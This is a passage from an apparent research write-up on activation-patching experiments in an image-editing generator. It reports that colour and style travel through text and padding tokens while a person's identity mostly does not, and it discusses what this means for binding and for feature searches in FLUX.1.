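Colour and style therefore travel mainly through the text tokens, even though the text doesn't mention them. Identity depends more on the direct route between images. But blocking the text route still destroyed identity in almost half of the cases, so Ge and colleagues' conclusion that identity bypasses the text is too strong.

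The researchers also copied text activations from one editing run into another that had the same instruction but a different reference. This transferred the colour in 92.0% of cases, the style in 87.6% and the person's identity in 0.7%. Copying only the activations of the padding tokens, the filler that brings every prompt to a fixed length, worked almost as well for colour (85.0%) and style (82.0%). Copying only the activations of the instruction's words transferred almost nothing.

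"Binding" here means a link between text tokens and a reference image, not the assignment of colours to objects. The colour tests used a plain coloured reference and asked for one object, so they don't show whether the generator could take a red cup and a blue book from a reference and keep each colour with its object. They do show that tokens without words can carry information that determines the picture. In FLUX.1 too, padding fills most of the text stream, and the text features that Mazur and colleagues examined in a late block mostly responded to the end-of-prompt token. A search for relations limited to features active on words like "left" could miss information stored in the padding and end-of-prompt tokens.
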